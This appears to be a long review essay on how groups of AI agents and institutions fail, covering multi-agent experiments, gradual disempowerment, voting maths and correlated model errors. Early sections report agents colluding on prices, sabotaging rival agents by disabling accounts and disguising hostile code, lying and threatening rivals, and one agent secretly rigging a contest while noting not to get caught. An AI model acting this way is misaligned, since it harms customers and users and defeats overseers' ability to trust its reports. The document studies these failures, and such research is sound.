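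This is harmless until the agents need something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The ten assistants with a shared resource had the same problem. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will run on different models and have different histories, but still to behave more alike than people would. Similarity also matters when agents vote or check one another's work, because a check adds little if the checker makes the same mistake.

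AI sellers that think alike can also stop competing. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they almost immediately began discussing how to avoid a price war, and they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they used the public price list to match one another's prices to the penny.

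Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because identical sellers in fierce competition should also end up charging the same price, just above what they paid. The gap between the matched price and the wholesale price matters more. The explicit agreements are much clearer evidence. They also illustrate what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment without social alignment, because every agent served its owner at customers' expense.

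### Losing what one member knows

A group can also fail when all its members want the right answer. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile tasks*, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. Each member also knows a fact that nobody else does, and these private facts together show that the other option is better. The group succeeds only if members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

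Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, who discussed two options, for example two job candidates, and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newer and more capable models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models chose correctly between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups often fail in the same way, by talking mainly about what everyone already knows.

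Making agents trust one another more would be a mistaken way to fix this. In a related test, an agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, accuracy fell to 62 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5. An agent that believed every colleague would do better on the hidden-profile tasks but worse on this one. Agents need a way to tell whom to believe, and Anthropic points out that people get a lot of help with this from reputations, courts and peer review.

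### When instructions conflict

In one of these experiments, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs, and disguised hostile code as someone else's work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. In 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, it ended in a truce.

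In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. But the 98 per cent figure is based only on how the runs ended. In some of them, a Mythos agent won by force before restoring the others' access. On a real company's systems, the damage done before a truce could matter more than how the conflict ended.

The original fault lay with the people who gave the instructions. Nobody could have satisfied all three requests, so better obedience would not have helped. The agents needed to notice the conflict and stop, which depends partly on individual judgement and partly on having someone to ask.

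### Do better models close the gap?

The complement claim would lose much of its support if better training removed all of these failures. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* tests this most carefully. It repeats its tasks with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. In the table, the ethics gap is how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, and the business advantage is how far they scored above them on business performance, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

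| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On the consultancy and hospital tasks, the gap almost disappeared. Teams improved while single agents scored about the same as before, so the new model was not more cautious everywhere. But in two of the ten consultancy scenarios, some teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

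The news task is the exception. Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount there, so the gap between them did not change. But a team of the newer agents scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than a single older agent, which may matter more than the gap to someone deciding whether to use such a team.

In the business columns, teams lost their advantage wherever the ethics gap closed. On these tasks, much of their effectiveness seems to have come from doing things a single agent would not do, so companies that use teams for their results may not want the fix.

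Anthropic's later experiments also had mixed results. Mythos 5 did far better than older models on the hidden-profile tasks and at reaching truces. But more capable models could also lock out rivals faster, and Anthropic concludes that cooperation does not simply improve with other abilities. When groups of agents built a game together, older models wrote a lot of conflicting code that never made it into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its work accepted.

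Conformity may even get worse as models get larger. De Marzo and colleagues compared larger and smaller models in three families and found that the larger ones tended to follow the majority more, though the effect was strong in only one family. The models they tested were fairly small and did little or no step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for the best current models.

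Training can also cause the problem. Anderson describes a test in which Claude agents ran competing businesses and lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. In that case the group's misconduct came from a fault in the individual model, but the fault became apparent only when the agents had rivals.

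Better behaviour in a group can also come at an individual user's expense. In several of the conflicts between Mythos 5 agents, the three agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest over whose version of the software ran best. The agent rewriting it in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its notes included a warning not to get caught. It won, and the losers gracefully gave up on what their users had asked for.

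## How institutions can stop serving the people they exist for

The agents in those experiments went wrong within hours, while researchers watched. Over many years, companies, schools and governments can stop serving the people they exist for, even if every AI model they use follows its instructions. One of the two main accounts of how this could happen is that institutions lose track of what people value. The other is that they stop depending on people and so have less reason to serve them.

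### From a wish for connection to quarterly revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) starts with someone who joins a social network to feel connected to other people. The recommendation system records her engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, but not that wish. The company tracks daily active users, advertisers track how often their ads appear, and investors track quarterly revenue.

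Suppose Ana spends 40 minutes on a social network arranging to see an old friend, and Ben spends 40 minutes there on videos he later wishes he had skipped. The company counts two daily users with 40 minutes each, advertisers get about the same number of views from both, and investors see about the same income. If anything, Ben is worth more to the company, because he will be back tonight while Ana is out with her friend. The figures are accurate and the software did what the company wanted, but the figures don't distinguish Ana's 40 minutes from the 40 minutes Ben regrets.

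Edelman and colleagues call this chain of users, AI systems, companies and markets a "stack", and use *full-stack alignment* to mean simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. They blame three things for the current failures. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as with Ana and Ben. Second, people find it hard to discover or express the goals they share. For example, when politicians press schools to raise test scores, parents and voters debate how to raise them, and nobody argues for educating creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, elections and regulation take years or decades to correct a mistake, by which time the technology has changed.

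Better information would help with the second cause and perhaps the third. It would help less with the first, because a company that knew all about Ben's regrets would still earn money from his scrolling.

### Better records of what people value

Most of the paper is nevertheless about information. Economists and AI developers usually work with *preferences*, which rank outcomes without giving reasons. A ranking looks the same whether someone puts career ahead of relationships out of ambition or under pressure from others. Some economists try to fix this by discarding choices people make under influences such as addiction. But someone has to decide which influences disqualify a choice, and the rankings provide no basis for that decision.

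Rankings also leave out the arguments behind people's preferences. One person defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another would limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. They could debate this and perhaps come closer to agreement, but a ranking makes their dispute look like a difference in taste. Rankings also miss the social side of some choices. Many people vote because they ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home, which has little to do with personal benefit.

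Ordinary language, as in a model constitution, can express much more of this, but Edelman and colleagues think it is too vague. Suppose a constitution tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which response is right, and the model may respond differently next time. Adding "but be safe" after an accident could make the model refuse to give any medical advice. People can also write slogans in free text. Someone who writes "Family Values" may have a considered view about child welfare, or may just be showing which side they are on.

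These criticisms apply most to short lists of principles. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting legal language. A constitution that included reasons and worked examples would presumably avoid some of the criticisms too.

Their alternative is *thick models of value*, structured records that restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They compare this to how a grammar constrains a language. One possible restriction is that a value must be part of living well for the person who holds it, which rules out things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth.

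The most concrete example is *moral graph elicitation*, which Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. They asked participants how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people started from an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection talked about giving her a chance to consult trusted mentors, or helping her connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser, at least in this situation. Those judgements link the values into a graph, and an algorithm uses the links to identify the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if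 their own value didn't win.

That is an encouraging result on a question that bitterly divides Americans. But a person who believes that scripture settles the matter might feel that the interview left out the one thing they came to say, which is the kind of loss thick models are meant to prevent. The method also produces only a set of winning values. Someone still has to train a model on them and persuade a company to give up revenue for them.

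Edelman and colleagues suggest "market intermediaries" to change what companies earn money from. An AI system would bargain on behalf of thousands of users with, for example, the company that runs their AI assistant. It would pay the company according to how much the users had benefited by their own standards, so Ben's wasted evening would cost the company money. The company would then have a strong reason to manipulate the measure of benefit. The paper lists how to prevent this as an open question.

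The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The *Aligning to context* entry in Shallow Review, a review of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of five full-time researchers work on them and closely related ideas.

### When institutions no longer need people

Even perfect records of what people value would not help much if institutions had no reason to act on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep institutions responsive to them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because no economy or government has ever been able to run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen what happens without it.

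The argument makes one very large assumption, that AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-maker, artist and friend. It doesn't assume that any AI system disobeys or tries to seize power.

Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Companies therefore sell largely to people who earned their money by working. If AI does the work, less money reaches those people, and companies have less reason to make what such customers want. A manager who foresees this may have little choice but to hand decisions to AI, since a firm that insists on human decisions could lose to a rival that doesn't. The process can also start before AI is able to do the work, because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect it to replace.

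Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

In culture, the need for people to spread ideas has always limited harmful ones. A community whose beliefs ruin it tends to lose out to others, and the beliefs disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and even read much of what circulates could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then adopt the character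 after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historians and political scientists who think this need pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. *Rentier states*, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same might be true of a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies.

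Automating police and armies would remove another check, because human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If alignment only means doing what the operator intends, an AI system that always obeyed such an order would count as aligned.

### Why the three do not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to rein in the economy, or on voters to rein in the state, often moves the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People may live well on it, but they would depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A government that protects people from manipulative AI-made media likewise gains power over what they can see and say. Giving voters more direct control over the government would guard against that, but it would also leave the government more exposed to manipulation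 if such media had already changed voters' minds.

Harm can also spread from one institution to another through the links between them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to seek influence, and perhaps much more money.

This is a good account of how each safeguard could fail, but it doesn't establish that they would all fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it, so Jedlička finds a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition implausible. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to explain how AI surveillance and policing could defeat them. They may be right about a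 fully automated state, but governments would still need taxpayers and soldiers for some time before then, and opposition during that period could change the outcome. Jedlička doesn't claim that the change would be for the better, and expects social conflict over AI to be a major source of disruption itself.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, rather than as something that needs a special theory. In a 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a new capability affects society only after developers turn it into a product, users learn how to work with it and, often, organisations and laws change. Each step slows the effects and gives people a chance to shape them. Air traffic control,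 for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. This comes close to the replacement claim. It is separate from their argument about slow adoption, and they say a reader can accept either one without the other.

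Economic data so far fit the argument about slow adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) cites the writer Derek Thompson's observations that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it, so both sides can explain rising wages for now. This is also a weakness in the gradual disempowerment argument, because it is hard to say what evidence over the next few years would count against it.

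Slow adoption is not a complete answer either, because the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself slow. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, but they still have to use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in *resilience*, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, with defences spread across many organisations. They concede that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record on all three.

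They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, by Weyl, Evans and White, reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic had released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors. Helping with that work is different from taking it over, but the 2025 assessment now looks too confident.

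### Would owners and voters keep control?

Even if AI did nearly all the work, people could still own the companies and elect the governments. But ownership may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats owned much of the old economy, but a new one was growing much faster. However, they lost power to other people, and a family can lose ground in a growing economy while staying rich. The example therefore supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

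Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because elected representatives would be in charge mostly in name. They would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Officials would also use AI to apply those laws, and anyone reviewing the results might need AI to understand them.

Formal power may be worth more than this suggests if people use it early. Norway was a stable democracy before it became a major oil producer. It kept taxing its citizens and is still a democracy. Rights that exist before oil money arrives can evidently survive it, although Norway has also continued to need its workers.

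Weyl and colleagues describe how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer. This is decent evidence that governments still have power over AI companies, but it is no evidence that citizens control how governments use it.

### What nobody has measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to track disempowerment. Statisticians could estimate AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They could also measure how complex legislation is becoming, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Even with this data, it would be hard to tell an official who uses AI to do her job better from one who has effectively handed the job over. Kulveit and colleagues list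 that distinction as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year. The rate comes from studies of outsourcing and of people who lose skills by relying on AI, and nobody has measured it in a real government. If the loss compounded and nothing offset it, an institution would lose half its capacity in a little over eight years. The paper also covers rates from 3 to 15 per cent, at which losing half would take between about 4 and 23 years.

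*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how real conversations with language models can disempower individual users. It distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests one way that individual disempowerment could lead to the structural kind. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but express values their human members don't really hold, competition will spread those values through the economy.

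*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a way to examine the organisations that align models, and illustrates it with an AI tutoring system. An analyst might, for example, count phrases such as "return on investment" and "fairness metrics" in a company's documents to see which kind of reasoning guides its choices. This method might show drift in what a company says about itself, though companies can choose their words.

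### Asking institutions to adapt

In 2026, Weyl and colleagues launched a programme called *reverse alignment* with a coalition of about two dozen people from research, industry, government and civil society. Reverse alignment means redesigning institutions, laws, skills and norms so that societies can use AI safely and share the benefits, whereas ordinary alignment fits AI systems to human values. Weyl and colleagues expect that unless societies make these changes, AI will raise output without making most people better off, produce more work than anyone can check, and strengthen governments faster than the safeguards against them.

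So far, the programme has mainly produced ideas. By September 2026, it had a founding essay, a website, a list of twelve "grand challenges" and an online discussion with six of the essay's authors, according to *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026). Scully was still inviting readers to help set up pilots and prototypes. A short Effective Altruism Forum post, *reverse alignment*, calls the idea plausible but hard to carry out, and hard to distinguish from existing efforts to prepare fields such as health care for AI.

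The founding essay presents reverse alignment as the neglected half of a two-sided problem, which is a version of the complement claim. An announcement for a second discussion, RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment*, goes further, arguing that the need to redesign institutions, more than any shortage of better models, increasingly limits how much people gain from AI and how safely they can use it. The claim about benefits has reasonable support, since economists have found that general-purpose technologies deliver their benefits only after heavy investment in new skills and ways of working, but that research provides little evidence about safety.

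Weyl and colleagues find history encouraging, but they mostly chose cases that worked, and some of those successes followed great suffering. The Bretton Woods agreement, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, came after a depression and two world wars. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that India's digital identity system helped hundreds of millions of people get access to financial services, but that its failures denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest. Reformed institutions can therefore also stop serving people.

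Other plans for reform have stalled. A 2020 report made 31 recommendations for renewing American democracy, in the hope of significant progress by 2026. In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) looks back at the report and finds that the common purpose it called for seems even more elusive now.

One of the programme's proposals bears directly on the loss of dependence. Weyl and colleagues want AI companies to pay the people whose writing and other work they train on, through collecting societies like those that distribute music royalties. They argue that the companies already have the figures needed to set prices, because training a model involves working out how much weight to give each source of data and how much additional data improves the model. Unlike a government handout, these payments would give people an income from being useful to AI companies. The payments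 would last only as long as the companies needed new human data that their own models couldn't match.

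## When groups judge better than individuals, and when they do not

Plans to redesign institutions often give more decisions to groups, such as expert panels or citizens' assemblies. AI developers do something similar when they have several models vote on an answer or check one another's work. In both cases, people hope the group will be right more often than its members. For questions with a right answer, such as whether a bridge can carry a certain load, mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when this happens. Combining people's values is a different problem, discussed later in the context of public input into model constitutions.

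### Majority votes

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, now called the *jury theorem*, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is right. Each member picks the right one with the same probability p. The members are also independent, so learning that one of them was wrong gives no clue about whether another was. If the number of members, n, is odd, the majority is right with probability

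P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. If three members are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time.

| Members | Majority right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 40% of the time | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time, but all copy one source half the time |
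|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

Majority voting in a large group amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong. If members are even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding enough of them makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Hidden-profile tasks deliberately create this situation by giving every member facts that favour the wrong option.

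In the last column, the members are not always independent. Half the time they judge for themselves, and half the time they all repeat one source, such as a newspaper article, that is right 60 per cent of the time. A group of 101 is then right with probability ½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.60, or 79 per cent. No group, however large, can exceed 80 per cent.

### Counting the independent opinions

The cost of copying is easier to calculate when people estimate a quantity and the group takes the average. Suppose each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective group size*:

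m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 people make errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the group's effective size is 100/20.8, or about 5 independent people. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective size of the original 100 to about 9.

Another way to see the value of different opinions is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

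crowd error = average error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance from the group's average estimate to the truth. Average error is the mean squared distance from each person's estimate to the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance from each estimate to the group's average. Suppose three people guess 8, 10 and 15 and the true value is 12. Their average is 11, so the crowd error is 1. The average error is the mean of 16, 4 and 9, or 9.67, and the diversity is the mean of 9, 1 and 16, or 8.67. Subtracting diversity from average error gives the crowd error, 9.67 − 8.67 = 1.

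Since diversity is never negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But more diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate. If the person who guessed 15 had guessed 24, diversity would rise from 8.67 to 50.67, but average error would rise by more, to 54.67. The crowd's error would therefore rise from 1 to 4, the same as the error of the person who guessed 10. Romaniega (2023) criticises the social scientist Scott Page in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* for overlooking this point in a lecture, but acknowledges that Page gets it right elsewhere.

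### Can a diverse team beat the best people?

Page is better known for the bolder claim that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers (Hong and Page, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, 2004). At the time, he attributed this to the best solvers' tendency to think alike (University of Michigan, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, 2004).

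In their model, a solver starts from one possible solution and either improves it or gets stuck. A team works in turns, each member starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions, *a* to *d*, where *d* is the best.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
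| *a* | 1/4 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 1/2 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 3/4 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1 | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value reached | | 12/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at *b*, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solvers 1 and 2 together go from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*, and they find *d* from any starting point.

The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on how good each solution is and that none ever makes a solution worse. It also assumes that every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, but that whenever the team hasn't found it, someone in the pool can improve on the team's current solution. Finally, it assumes a pool so large that the "team of the best" consists entirely of copies of one solver.

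The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the arguments "fundamentally flawed". She considered the theorem trivial and found it false as first stated. If two solutions are equally good, one solver can move the team from the first to the second while another moves it back, and the team never reaches the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but the charge of triviality is harder to answer. Romaniega shows that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Copies of one imperfect solver must fail somewhere, while for any solution short of the best, a large enough random team will include someone who can improve on it. The same assumptions imply that such a team would always find the best solution and agree on it unanimously, which is unrealistic for most committees.

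Solvers 2 and 3 together reach an average value of 13/16, against 12/16 for solver 1. This shows that two weaker solvers with different blind spots can beat a stronger one, which is the part of the result worth keeping. Romaniega is wrong to say that no team in the example can beat solver 1 without including it.

Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019) have replied to Thompson, mainly about the computer simulations that accompanied the theorem. Singer argues that the random teams did well because they were diverse, while Thompson had credited the random selection itself. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which ability wins, but only by assuming that one member of the diverse team makes a solution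 worse while nobody on the able team ever does. Both theorems depend heavily on their assumptions.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical problems. Teams also do better when they can recognise an improvement. Hong and Page assume that nobody makes things worse, which is close to true when AI agents write a computer-checked proof, because the checker rejects invalid steps, but a committee choosing an economic policy has no such checker.

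### Prediction markets

A *prediction market* gives people a reason to act on what they know without having to persuade anyone. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a rocket launches by June, and it costs 40 cents. An engineer who has seen good test results and puts the chance at 60 per cent can expect to make 20 cents on each contract she buys. Her purchases push the price up, while people with bad news sell and push it down, so the price can come to reflect facts that no single trader knows. Unlike a vote, a market also gives people who know nothing a reason to stay out. But the price means little if few people trade, or if all the traders read the same reports. A rich trader can distort it for a while, and someone who can delay the launch can profit by doing so. Markets work poorly for distant events, because traders have to tie up their money for years, and for disasters after which nobody could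 collect. They also can't settle questions whose answers nobody will ever be able to check.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies does not guarantee independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer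 key, which would cause correct answers to be counted as shared mistakes.

Shared judgements can greatly affect the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure unfairness directly.

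Different models also make similar forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much the models share faults, because when a surprising event happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely errs in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

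*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel whose members made the same kinds of error independently. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

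Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six on the same tasks. This comparison may favour people, because people also supplied the right answers. Beating the best member is a demanding standard, because nobody knows which member is best until someone has marked the answers. A vote at least protects a user from relying on the worst member alone.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but 15 people guessing independently among four options would include a right answer about as often. The paper therefore overstates what the models know when it concludes that they collectively know the answers but no vote can extract them.

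Instead of having several models vote, a program could choose which one to trust on each question, though it would still fail whenever every model was wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine how often this happens. For example, here are two groups of three models answering four questions.

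| Question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three models | None |
| 2 | Model 1 | Models 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Model 2 | Models 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Model 3 | Models 2 and 3 |

In both groups, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in group A and only one in group B. A program that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one would get three right in group A and all four in group B.

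Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the rate was higher, at 12.7 per cent, on graduate-level science questions without answer options. In a separate test of 15 models, the best scored 92.3 per cent, while always choosing the right model for each question would have scored 96.7. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, and none achieved more than a small part of that gain.

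A developer who uses one model to check another worries most about *false agreement*, in which both accept the same false claim. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a system and its checker each err on 20 per cent of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err on the same case 9.8 per cent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2 per cent. Reducing both error rates to 15 per cent instead lowers it to 6.8 per cent, so improving the accuracy of both can help more than making their errors less correlated.

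The measurements in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) fit this arithmetic. The study used simple classifiers trained to judge claims from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly.

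Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. In some tests, as many as 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11 per cent were. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

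### People and AI together

Combining people with AI systems has been disappointing on average, although they might complement each other better than two AI systems do because they should make more varied mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also included AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern.

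Choosing the better of the two after each experiment slightly overstates how good the winner is, because luck partly determines which one does better. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems were probably much less capable than current ones.

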